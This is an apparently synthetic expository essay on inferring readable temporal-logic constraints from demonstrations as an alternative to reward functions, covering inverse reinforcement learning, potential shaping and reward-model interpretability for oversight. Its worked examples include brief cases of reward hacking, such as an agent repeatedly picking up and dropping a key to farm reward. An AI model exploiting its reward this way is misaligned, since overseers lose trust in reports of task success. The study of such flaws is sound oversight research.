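# Inferring human-readable formal constraints to specify agent behaviour, as an alternative to reward functions

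## Background: rewards, demonstrations and temporal logic

Specification inference is the task of working out, from recordings of acceptable behaviour, an explicit rule that the behaviour obeys. The rule can be a simple list of places to avoid or a formula about the order in which things must happen. The task arises in the design of learned agents, which are systems that choose actions in an environment over time. Designers usually tell such an agent what to do through a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action, and the agent learns to maximise the total. An inferred rule is another way to specify what the agent should do. It is appealing because a person might be able to read it, correct it and have a machine check behaviour against it.

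### Rewards and the Markov decision process

This small grid is enough to show the main ideas. The agent starts at the top left and moves one tile at a time, up, down, left or right, until it reaches the yellow tile.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | start | red (lava) | yellow (charger, the goal) |
| Bottom row | blue (water) | brown (drying mat) | plain |

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) uses a larger grid with the same colours and the same task. The agent must reach yellow without touching red, and if it steps in water, it must dry off on brown before charging.

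The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (here the six tiles), a set of actions (the four moves), the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, explains that this is a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that still matters. A state that records only the agent's tile does not meet this requirement if the drying rule counts, because the tile does not show whether the agent is wet.

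The agent maximises its expected return, the sum of rewards r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Discounting also allows policies to be compared on tasks that never end. MIT's *Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a set of course notes, gives the example of two policies that earn 1 and 2 per step. Without a discount, both totals grow to infinity, so the better policy no longer has the higher total.

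Suppose entering yellow earns 10, every other move earns nothing, and γ is 0.9. The route across the lava takes two moves and is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The detour along the bottom row takes four moves and is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. An agent that maximises this reward walks through the lava. To make it take the detour, the designer has to penalise entering red by more than 1.71.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

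Often nobody has written down a suitable reward, but someone can show what they want. A trace is a recorded sequence of states and actions, and a demonstration is a trace from someone doing the task acceptably. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations in an MDP and looks for a reward function that explains them.

Many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) starts by characterising all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. In the grid, penalties of 2, 20 and 2,000 on the red tile all make the detour the best route. So does a reward of zero everywhere, since every route then ties for best. More data from the same world does not rule out the zero reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that no single experiment can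 rule out a constant reward. An indifferent agent may happen to behave exactly like one with a goal, so an algorithm that always recognised indifferent agents would misidentify some agents that do have goals.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that ambiguity about the reward is harmless if all the plausible rewards lead to the same outcome in a given application. Penalties of 2 and 20 produce the same behaviour as long as the grid stays as it is. If the charger becomes worth 20, though, the lava route earns 18 minus the penalty and the detour earns 14.58. The agent with the penalty of 2 now crosses the lava, while the agent with the penalty of 20 still goes round.

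People are also imperfect demonstrators, and a strict assumption of optimality has no room for a single slip. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a probability model that much later work adopts. For a world without randomness it reads

P(trace) = exp(R(trace)) / Z,

where R is the total reward of the trace and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible traces, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Traces with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The form comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Many distributions over traces match the demonstrators' average behaviour, measured by counts of features such as red tiles entered, and this one adds no further preference among traces beyond that match. Where moves have random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues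 multiply in the transition probabilities, an approximation that assumes the randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

Under this model, even mistakes provide information about the reward. If the demonstrator chooses only between the two routes in the grid and takes the detour nine times in ten, the detour's reward must exceed the lava route's by ln 9, or about 2.2. With the goal still worth 10 and red the only other tile with a reward, the penalty on red is about 3.9. The all-zero reward no longer fits, because it would make the two routes equally common.

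Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS records of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of the distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 72.4% for predicting the fastest route and 75.3% for an earlier method that looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations clearly better than any alternative.

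The model shrinks the set of fitting rewards without reducing it to one. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the exact remainder. For a policy π, every reward of the form

rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a|s) + νₜ(s) − γ E[νₜ₊₁(s′)]

produces that same policy, where s′ is the next state and ν is any function of time and state that ends at zero. In a world without randomness the ν terms cancel along every trace except for a constant fixed by the starting state. They never change which route is better, so no demonstration in that world can reveal them. The problem is still live: *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proposes to narrow the set by penalising rewards that make unobserved actions look optimal, and then to pick a reward that separates the demonstrators as far as possible from a policy known to be bad. Even that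 choice need not be unique.

### Propositions and temporal logic

Formulas describe behaviour in terms of propositions, named facts that are true or false in each state. In the grid the propositions are the colours, and a labelling function lists which of them hold on each tile. A trace then becomes a sequence of sets of propositions. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli introduced in 1977 for checking programs, combines propositions with "not", "and", "or" and "if … then", and adds operators about time. Bisping, Loch and colleagues (2026), in *Tempus fugit*, a browser game that teaches people to read such formulas, give compact definitions for finite traces. At a given position in the trace:

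- G φ ("always φ") holds if φ holds now and at every later position.
- F φ ("eventually φ") holds if φ holds now or at some later position.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds if ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every position from now up to, but not including, that one.
- φ S ψ ("φ since ψ") holds if ψ holds now or held earlier, and φ has held at every position after that one, up to and including now.

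Another useful operator is O φ ("once φ"), which holds if φ is true now or was true earlier. Papers use different letters for these operators. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first position.

Three rules for the grid show how the translation goes. "Never touch red" is G ¬red, where ¬ means "not". "Reach yellow, and do not touch red on the way" is ¬red U yellow. This second formula fails if the agent never arrives, and in a task that went on after charging it would permit lava later. The drying rule, adapted from Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, is

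G((yellow ∧ O blue) → (¬blue S brown)).

In words: whenever the agent is on yellow and has ever been on blue, it must have visited brown and stayed off blue since.

The detour visits five tiles: start, blue, brown, plain, yellow. To evaluate the drying rule, work out each part at each position.

| Position | Tile | yellow ∧ O blue | ¬blue S brown | Whole implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | false | false | true |
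| 1 | blue | false | false | true |
| 2 | brown | false | true | true |
| 3 | plain | false | true | true |
| 4 | yellow | true | true | true |

An "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so it holds at positions 0 to 3. At position 4 the agent is on yellow and was on blue at position 1, so the second part must also be true. It is, because brown was true at position 2 and blue is false at positions 3 and 4. The implication is therefore true at every position, and the trace satisfies the formula. If the water and the drying mat are swapped, the agent visits brown at position 1 and blue at position 2. The second part is then false at position 4, so the trace violates the formula, even though it contains each colour the same number of times as before.

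LTL originally described infinite traces, and a formula's meaning can change on a finite one. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) uses G F kitchen for a robot that must keep returning to the kitchen. On a finite recording, the same formula holds whenever the robot is in the kitchen at the last step. Past operators are mostly a convenience, since *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (Hausmann, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that formulas built only from them can express the same properties of finite traces as formulas built from future operators. The paper also uses the common terms "safety property" and "guarantee property". A safety property, such as G ¬red, must hold on every initial stretch of a trace, so one bad step violates it permanently. A guarantee property, such as F yellow, needs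 to hold on only one initial stretch.

Signal temporal logic (STL) is used for robots with continuous motion. It replaces propositions with thresholds on real-valued signals and attaches time intervals to the operators. For example, STL can express "For the next ten seconds, stay at least half a metre from the wall." It also provides a degree of satisfaction, which Tumova and colleagues define for "always" as the smallest margin over the interval. A robot whose closest distance to the wall is 0.7 metres satisfies the example by a margin of 0.2 metres.

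### Constraints, penalties, learned costs and specifications

The literature on learning from demonstrations uses overlapping terms for different concepts. A constraint is a condition that acceptable behaviour must never violate, such as G ¬red (never enter red). It doesn't specify a goal, so an agent that never moves satisfies it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual mathematical form, the constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises reward among the policies whose expected total cost is at most ε. If entering red has a cost of 1 and ε is 0, the constraint is hard and the agent never enters red. Raising ε to 0.05 makes the constraint soft, which is weaker than "must never" in the everyday sense, because the agent may enter red on one trip in twenty.

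A penalty is a number inside the reward, so the agent can trade it against other rewards. Liu and colleagues show how a ban and a penalty can explain the same demonstrations but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. In their example, the shortest path passes through some state and earns 10, a second path avoids the state and earns 9, and the demonstrator always takes the second. Either a ban on the state or a penalty of 1.5 would explain this choice. In a world where the second path earns only 8, the ban still keeps the agent off the shortest path, but the penalised agent takes it because it is worth 8.5 after the penalty. Whether the ban is the better generalisation depends on what the demonstrator had in mind, since people will accept some of the things they avoid if the reward is large enough.

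Many inference methods output a learned cost function, especially where states are continuous. A typical method trains a neural network to estimate the probability φ(s, a) that action a is safe in state s, and sets the cost to 1 − φ or −log φ. This cost acts as a constraint because it goes into the inequality of a constrained MDP. But it is a set of network weights, no easier for a person to inspect than a learned reward, so a paper that reports inferring constraints has not necessarily produced anything readable. Liu and colleagues accordingly treat interpretability as a separate goal for constraint learning.

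A full task specification covers the goal as well as the prohibitions. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues define a specification as the set of acceptable traces of a fixed length, so each trace is either acceptable or not. Intersecting the sets for several requirements gives the traces that satisfy all of them, such as those that avoid red, reach yellow and obey the drying rule. A constraint is also a specification, though usually an incomplete one.

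### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether a system satisfies a specification, and validation checks whether the specification matches what people want. *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) treats these as separate steps. Its tool observes how programs use a software interface, such as the calls that open, use and close a network connection, and summarises the common pattern as a small state machine. A person inspects the state machine before a verification tool uses it to search programs for violations. In the paper's example program, a rarely taken branch exits without closing the connection. The tool can mine the correct pattern from traces of ordinary runs, and checking every path against that pattern could then expose the bug.

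The detour in the grid fits both "never touch red" and "never enter the top middle tile", so a policy that takes it passes verification against either rule. Which rule the demonstrator meant is a question of validation, and the answer matters once the lava moves. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, observe that if a learner sees only acceptable traces, the smallest formula that fits them is "true". This formula is the logical counterpart of the all-zero reward. Every trace satisfies it, so any agent would pass verification against it.

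### Origins

The subject draws on two earlier lines of research. One is specification mining for software, which began with Ammons and colleagues and later adopted temporal logic. *Mining Secure Behavior of Hardware Designs* (2021) traces that change through the miners Javert (2008), which assembles large specifications from small patterns, and Texada (2015), which fills in LTL templates that the user supplies. The other is inverse reinforcement learning, from Ng and Russell's paper in 2000 to the maximum-entropy model in 2008. Work in 2017 combined the two. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, adapted a method for inferring formulas about finite-state machines to agents whose actions have random outcomes. The same year, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues replaced the reward in the maximum-entropy model with a yes-or-no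 specification. In 2018 Chou and colleagues, working from control theory, inferred forbidden regions of the state space by comparing safe demonstrations with trajectories that were better by the task's objective and that the demonstrator could have taken but did not.

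## The case for inspectable constraints, and what a reward function hides

The argument for inferring rules instead of rewards is mainly about oversight. Someone has to judge whether an agent is fit to use, correct it when it isn't, and work out who is responsible when it does harm. Six premises lead from that need to inferred formulas:

1. A reward function does not let an overseer tell what the agent will do.
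2. A formula can state the behaviour the overseer wants.
3. An algorithm can infer that formula from demonstrations.
4. The inferred formula is the one the demonstrator had in mind.
5. People can read the formula correctly.
6. Designers can make the agent keep to it.

If all six hold, an overseer can review an agent before deployment by reading its rules, and can correct a wrong rule without changing the others. After an accident, investigators can tell from the record whether the agent broke a rule or followed a bad one. If it broke a rule, the fault lies with the people who were supposed to enforce it, and if it followed a bad one, with whoever approved that rule.

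Only premise 1 is about rewards. If it is false, an overseer could just inspect the reward, and there would be much less reason to want the other five premises.

### Early statements of the argument

In 2016 Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark suggested that machines could learn human values through inverse reinforcement learning. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz objected in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (2017) that the method leaves no rules or values that people can look up and change. They called this "opaque training". It is hard to see why such a system chose an action or to trace which examples taught it to.

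Arnold and colleagues base their standard on how people judge one another. We ask what someone meant to do, why, under which norm, and what they would have done in other circumstances. A robot in a queue might be able to report that it is doing what it has learned standing in line looks like, but a bystander may want the reason (it is waiting for a ticket) or the norm (how a queue works). Arnold and colleagues also want people to be able to correct a machine while it is acting, before a mistake compounds. They conclude that a machine has to represent legal, ethical and moral principles explicitly and use them in its decisions.

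In one of their examples, a shop sells a trinket for $30 that is worth $60 to the agent, and the penalty for being caught stealing is 100. Ignoring a small penalty for time spent in the shop, buying is worth 30 and stealing is worth 60 − 100p, where p is the probability of being caught. The agent steals whenever p is below 0.3, and a second agent that infers its reward function from the first agent's behaviour will learn to steal too. Inferring a formula would not solve this problem by itself, because demonstrations by thieves contain no evidence for "always pay". The hope is that someone who reads the inferred rules will notice that this rule is missing, which is probably harder than noticing a wrong one.

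In the same year, Kasenberg and Scheutz argued that human instructors can find reward functions difficult to understand and correct, and that some moral and social goals depend on history in ways a reward may not capture. Their algorithm instead searches for a short formula that explains the demonstrations, so it optimises partly for ease of reading. Both papers argue that reward functions are difficult for instructors, but neither tests this in an experiment with instructors.

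Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, describe a norm that depends on history, in which a care robot should help a person if and only if the person's most recent signal was consent. A formula with "until" can state this rule directly. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, working with states that recorded the current signal but not the last one given, chose the wrong action on 30% to 70% of steps in every one of 500 trials. Kasenberg and colleagues argue that to add the last signal to the state, designers would have to know in advance which part of the history the norm depends on, which is close to knowing the norm already.

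A related caution for premise 4 is that an inferred formula could fit every demonstration, and even match the words the demonstrator would use, but still miss the rule's purpose. *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (Arnold and Scheutz) argues that rigid interpretation often fails to capture the spirit of a norm.

### Reading a reward and predicting behaviour

Whether premise 1 is true depends on what the overseer wants to find out. An overseer who reads a reward function learns how much reward each state and action earns. To predict the optimal policy, the overseer has to work out which behaviour earns the highest total reward. To predict what the trained agent will do, the overseer has to work out what policy the learning algorithm will reach after limited training, which may not be optimal.

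A reward function can be easy to read without making the agent's behaviour easy to predict. In the grid from the previous section, with the charger still worth 10 and γ still 0.9, suppose entering the lava earns −2. The lava route is then worth 7 and the detour 7.29, so the optimal agent takes the detour. If entering the lava earns −1.5 instead, the lava route is worth 7.5, so the optimal agent goes through the lava. A person comparing the two rewards would have no reason to suspect that they lead to different routes. The agent switches routes at a penalty of 1.71, a threshold that depends on the map and the discount factor as well as on the reward.

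A computer can do this calculation for six tiles, and for any decision process small enough to solve exactly. Premise 1 is false in such a world for an overseer who has the reward, an accurate map and a solver. It becomes plausible when the world is too large to solve or nobody has a good model of it, which is the case in most places where people would want to use a learned agent.

There is also an argument that rewards are the best thing to inspect. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) suggest that an agent's objective may be much simpler than its means of achieving it, and that this gap will grow as agents become more capable. In an example they borrow from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a friend drives a visitor through an unfamiliar city to the airport. The visitor cannot predict any of the turns but can predict where the journey will end.

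This is a good reason to want to know an agent's goal. But a passenger who knows only the destination can't tell whether the driver will speed or run a red light. Constraints usually cover this kind of conduct, on the way to a goal that everyone already understands.

### Potential shaping: the same policy from an unreadable reward

Two rewards can lead to the same optimal behaviour when one is easy to read and the other is badly misleading. A standard way to construct such a pair is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999 as a way to speed up learning. Choose any function Φ that gives a number, called a potential, to each state. Then replace the reward r for moving from state s to state s′ with

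r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This example uses the grid with a reward of −2 for red and 10 for yellow. The potential is 0 on the start and yellow tiles, 20 on red, −10 on blue, 10 on brown and 20 on the plain tile. The rewards for the moves on the two routes are then as follows.

| Move | Original reward r | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Shaped reward r′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| start to red | −2 | 18 − 0 | 16 |
| red to yellow | 10 | 0 − 20 | −10 |
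| start to blue | 0 | −9 − 0 | −9 |
| blue to brown | 0 | 9 + 10 | 19 |
| brown to plain | 0 | 18 − 10 | 8 |
| plain to yellow | 10 | 0 − 20 | −10 |

The values in the last column give both routes the same totals as before. The lava route is worth 16 − 0.9 × 10 = 7, and the detour is worth −9 + 0.9 × 19 + 0.81 × 8 − 0.729 × 10 = 7.29, so the agent still takes the detour. Someone reading the column would wrongly conclude that the agent is drawn to lava and avoids the charger.

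The totals agree because the added terms cancel. Entering red adds 0.9 × 20 = 18 to the return. Leaving red one step later subtracts 20, which the discount reduces to 18. Over a whole trace of T moves, the shaped return equals the original return plus γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). If the potential of the final state is zero, the returns differ only by −Φ(first state), which no policy can affect. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) points out that the ranking of policies therefore stays the same whatever the rules of movement are. This equivalence is stronger than the one between lava penalties of 2 and 20, which produce the same route only until something in the grid changes.

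The condition on the final state matters for tasks that end. If yellow had a potential of 10, the lava route would gain 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and the detour 0.656 × 10 = 6.56, because the detour arrives later. The totals would be 15.1 and 13.85, so the agent would cross the lava.

Shaping also creates a problem for rewards inferred from behaviour. The terms that maximum-entropy inference cannot determine have the same form as the shaping terms with the sign reversed. So the demonstrations don't favour the readable version of a reward over one like that in the last column of the table.

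### Inspecting learned rewards in small worlds

Jenner and Gleave tried to remove this kind of clutter automatically. Their program searches over potentials for the equivalent reward with the smallest average absolute value, which pushes many entries towards zero. Over the six moves in the table, the absolute values add up to 22 for the original reward and 72 for the shaped one. A second version minimises how much the reward changes from one move to the next.

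They tested both on 10 × 10 grids. In one grid, the true reward was 1 on a single goal square and 0 elsewhere. They obscured it with either random shaping or shaping based on the distance to the goal, and the program recovered something close to the original each time.

Learned rewards were harder to interpret. Jenner and Gleave trained rewards on synthetic demonstrations and on synthetic comparisons between pieces of behaviour. Even after simplification, the rewards learned from comparisons looked very noisy, and those learned from demonstrations were even further from the true reward. Shaping alone could not explain the noise, so the algorithms had apparently learned real errors rather than a more complicated version of the true reward. Knowing this is useful to an overseer, but it does not show how the errors will affect an agent's behaviour.

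Michaud and colleagues had run into that difficulty two years earlier. They trained neural networks to predict the true reward in simple image-based worlds, an easier task than learning from human behaviour. They used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image where a change would most affect the output. In one world, the agent earned a reward of 1 for covering a goal block, which appeared at random in one of two corners. A correct reward function has to compare the images before and after a move, but the map showed that the learned function depended almost entirely on the image after the move.

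Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned a shortcut, outputting 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if not. This works in the training world because the block is hidden when the agent covers it. They tested the guess with images that could not occur in that world. The output was close to 1 with no goal block, close to 0 with two blocks when the agent covered one of them, and strongly negative with many blocks.

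The inspection found a real mistake, but when Michaud and colleagues put two goal blocks in the world and trained agents on the faulty reward, those agents earned almost the same true reward as agents trained on the correct one. The faulty outputs were slightly negative away from the goals and about zero on them, which was enough to send an agent to a goal. The mistake would matter in some other worlds. For example, if touching an object removed all the goal blocks, the faulty reward would lead the agent to touch that object and earn no true reward.

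Atari games gave a similar result. In Breakout, the learned reward depended mostly on the position of the ball, as one would hope. In Seaquest, it depended on the score display, which changes when the player earns a point. Removing the display made the predicted reward much noisier, but a policy trained on the noisier reward performed somewhat comparably on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues conclude that existing tools can detect a shift in the rewards, but that an overseer cannot use these tools alone to determine whether an agent trained on the shifted rewards would act differently.

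*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) tries to explain a learned reward through examples of behaviour. For a stretch of behaviour, the algorithm finds an alternative from the same starting point that earns a different average reward, and presents the two side by side. The comparison might show, for example, that a car loses reward by swerving. The researchers applied the method to a reward learned from 1,000 demonstrations in a grid representing a burning building with seven people to rescue.

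Wehner and colleagues used a neural network in place of a human reader. They trained it on 800 such pairs, described by 46 hand-chosen features, and tested how well it predicted the rewards of new stretches of behaviour. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the true values, so they accounted for roughly a third of the variation at best. The network did much worse with randomly generated alternatives. A correlation of 0.60 is still modest, given that the network can use dozens of features at once, and the study did not test whether people learn more or less from the same pairs.

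### Reward models for language models

The learned rewards with the widest effect today are used to train language models. A reward model is usually itself a language model, modified to output a score for a response to a prompt. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of responses, then train another model to produce responses that it scores highly.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty of a public ranking. They used a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, and scored every possible response of a single token, the word or word fragment from which these models build text. That meant about 128,000 responses for some models and 256,000 for others.

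The rankings differed sharply, even between two models by the same developer. One gave its highest scores to variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope", along with "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012, and its lowest mainly to slurs and words for violence. The other ranked "freedom" first and gave its lowest scores mainly to fragments of computer code, but "homosexuals" received the second-lowest score. Christian and colleagues think that low score comes from training data in which the names of minority groups appear disproportionately often in unsafe or rejected responses.

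The scores also depended on things that developers probably did not intend. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. For the "greatest thing" prompt, this held in eight of the ten models, and in five after allowing for how positive each word is. When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever, the ranking was not simply the reverse of the ranking for the best, and some tokens, including "sonder" and "depends", scored well on both.

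This is strong evidence that reward models contain preferences their developers did not choose, and that an outsider can find some of them. However, the method does not extend far, because a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 66 billion two-token responses. For longer responses, Christian and colleagues had to search for high and low scores instead of scoring every response. The top scores also do not show what a finished language model will write. Christian and colleagues found that the most likely tokens from fine-tuned language models were mostly common words such as "The" and "A".

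Two recent tools analyse the reward model's internal activity instead of its outputs. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) uses the fact that the final score is a weighted sum of this activity. Each layer adds a contribution to the activity, so the score splits exactly into one part for each component. To test whether these parts show which components matter, Nadaf replaced each component's activity on a good response with its activity on a worse one and measured how far the score moved. If they do, ranking the components by their parts of the score should agree with ranking them by how far the score moved.

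A component's contribution to the reward score did not reliably predict how much the score changed when its activity was replaced. Across 64 components, the average rank correlation between the two was −0.256 in one widely used reward model and −0.027 in another. For one pair of responses compared on helpfulness, the last feed-forward layer made the largest contribution to the score, at 5.6, but replacing its activity had almost no effect. Replacing the activity of the first feed-forward layer moved the score by 30. Nadaf suggests that other parts of the network can compensate for a missing late layer but not for a missing early one. Each average covers only three pairs of responses, with one correlation per pair, so it could easily change with more data. Still, these results show that an exact breakdown of a reward can mislead someone who wants to know what caused it.

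*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model built to be readable from the start. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The reward is a weighted sum of the active features' strengths, with learned weights. GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature based on texts that activate it. A feature labelled as harmful actions and advice has a negative weight, and one labelled as calculations and programming has a positive weight.

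This design allows a version of the single-rule correction that, according to the argument, only formulas are supposed to allow. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant, scores for the preferred responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while the distribution of other scores hardly changed. Readability did not reduce accuracy. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models favour the better response. GPT-4.1 scored 72.3, and the best of the other open models listed scored 72.5.

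It is still far from a list of rules. The largest version has about 65,000 features, and up to 192 of them can contribute to a single score. The labels are also imprecise. The texts that activate the feature labelled "ethical considerations" include advice about protecting private information, but also a stock closing line that invites further questions. An overseer who raised that feature's weight to encourage ethical behaviour might also get more of these closing lines.

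### Rewards as programs and decision trees

The best objection to premise 1 is that this evidence is mostly sound but isn't about rewards. The rewards in these studies were hard to read because they were neural networks. Constraints can also be neural networks, as many learned cost functions are, and a reward can be a short table, a program or a decision tree. The grid reward fits in one line: if the tile is red, −2; otherwise, if it is yellow, 10; otherwise, 0. On this view, legibility depends on the representation, so comparing a network with a formula shows nothing about rewards and constraints.

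Wehner and colleagues list three groups that learned rewards as decision trees between 2020 and 2022, but warn that readable representations can perform worse. An alternative is to learn a complicated reward first and then fit a simple tree to it. Michaud and colleagues were wary of this because the tree may leave out the flaw the overseer is looking for. For language models, Wu's 2025 survey *Sailing by the Stars* lists poor interpretability as a weakness of rewards that consist of a single number. It also describes rewards written as critiques and rewards computed from fixed rules. DeepSeek-R1, for example, learned to reason using rewards from rules that anyone can read, which checked whether an answer was correct and in the right format.

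Zhou and Li (2021), in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, combined a readable reward with learning from demonstrations. A person writes a short program that names the events that matter and leaves the amounts blank. An algorithm then fills in the blanks, looking for amounts under which the best behaviour is indistinguishable from the demonstrations. Zhou and Li report that these programs led to better agents than existing methods of reward learning on complex tasks, with only a few demonstrations. (Reward machines, which represent a reward as a small state machine, are another readable form, though Zhou and Li note that large ones are hard to follow.)

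The main example also shows what a readable reward leaves out. An agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The program names each of these events, along with dropping the key and closing the door. Suppose the agent earns 1 for picking up the key, loses 0.5 for dropping it and earns 10 for reaching the goal. An agent that spends 100 moves picking up and dropping the key earns 25, more than it gets for finishing the task, even though every line of the program looks sensible.

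Zhou and Li let the designer add conditions on the reward amounts, such as that no event may be rewarded more than reaching the goal. The amounts in this example meet that condition, but the agent can still gain reward by repeating the loop. To prevent this, the designer has to think of the loop in advance and require the penalty for dropping the key to be at least as large as the reward for picking it up. Zhou and Li also warn that if the penalty for closing the door is too high, an agent that has not finished training may learn to avoid the door, even though the optimal policy goes through it. Someone who read the program and worked out the optimal policy correctly could then still be wrong about how that agent behaves.

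Jenner and Gleave raise the same problem for shaped rewards. Two rewards with identical optimal policies can differ in how easy they are to learn from, so the same algorithm may produce different agents from them. The simplified reward that an overseer reads may therefore not describe the agent trained on the original.

Formulas have a similar weakness. "Never touch red" is readable only if "red" has a definite meaning. Kasenberg and colleagues concede that if a system learns its propositions from raw sensor data, the result may be less interpretable. When the propositions are the outputs of neural networks, a reader can follow the formula's logic but has no definitions for its terms.

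### What a prohibition adds

The objection defeats premise 1 in its simple form. Some rewards are easy to read, some constraints are hard to read, and in a small enough world a computer can predict the best behaviour from any reward. Even when both are perfectly legible, constraints still differ from rewards because they rule things out rather than trading them off.

In the grid with −2 for lava and 10 for the charger, the agent takes the detour through the water. If the owner wants the robot to stay dry and adds a penalty of 1 for entering water, the detour is worth 6.29 and the lava route is still worth 7, so the robot crosses the lava. Changing one readable number about water has changed whether the robot avoids lava. The robot did nothing wrong by the standard of its reward, so there is also no violation to investigate afterwards.

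Now suppose the robot follows the rule G ¬red, "never touch red", and the owner adds G ¬blue, "never touch blue". The original specification already allowed every trace that the longer one allows, so adding a rule can never permit a path into the lava that was forbidden before. An overseer can tell this from the specification alone, without a map or a discount factor. If the robot touches red, the record will show the step at which it broke the rule.

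But the constraints also prevent the robot from reaching the charger, because they forbid both ways out of the starting tile. The owner can't tell this from the two formulas alone. Someone has to look at the map, just as they would with a reward. The guarantee also applies only to hard constraints. A designer can get a similar guarantee from a reward by making the penalty for lava larger than anything the robot could gain from crossing it, but the penalty then works as a prohibition.

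Premise 1 is therefore more defensible if it claims only that a reader can't tell from a reward function alone, even a perfectly legible one, whether a particular event will happen. That also depends on every alternative open to the agent. With a prohibition, the reader can tell that the one event it names won't happen, provided that its propositions mean what the reader thinks they mean and the agent obeys it.

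## What rewards and logical formulas can each express

Premise 2 is that a formula can express the behaviour the overseer wants. Rewards and formulas can each express some tasks that the other cannot, so for some tasks there is a reason beyond readability to prefer a formula.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob. Alice can convey it only through a Markov reward, which ignores earlier history. They consider three forms that the task could take:

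- A set of acceptable policies. All of them must earn the highest expected return from the starting state, and every other policy must earn less.
- An ordering of policies. Alice might rank some as great, some as good and some as bad, and the returns must follow that ranking.
- An ordering of traces of a fixed length. Alice might want Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a subgoal within twenty.

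A specification is an ordering of traces with only two ranks.

Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks of each form have no Markov reward. Their smallest counterexample has two states and two actions. For example, a robot might clean room A and then room B, and can sweep or mop in each. Alice wants it to sweep one room and mop the other. The rewards for sweeping and mopping are sA and mA in room A, and sB and mB in room B.

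| Room A | Room B | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| sweep | mop | yes | sA + γmB |
| mop | sweep | yes | mA + γsB |
| sweep | sweep | no | sA + γsB |
| mop | mop | no | mA + γmB |

The two acceptable returns add up to sA + mA + γ(sB + mB), and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable returns were higher than both unacceptable ones, their sum would be higher too, but the sums are equal, so no choice of rewards works. The same argument applies to policies, because a robot that alternates between the rooms forever, always doing the same job in the same room, earns one of these returns multiplied by 1/(1 − γ²). In LTL, the task is F sweep ∧ F mop.

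To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward. Random sets are probably not much like the tasks people want done, so we can't infer from this how often designers will run into the problem. The researchers also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it needs a model of the world. A task may also have a suitable reward in each of several worlds but no single reward that works in all of them.

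### Several objectives, risk, and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study three families of tasks that designers are more likely to want. They require the reward to rank all policies in the right order, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex world and the order of the others therefore matters too. If a designer only wanted one particular deterministic policy to be optimal, there would always be a reward that made it so.

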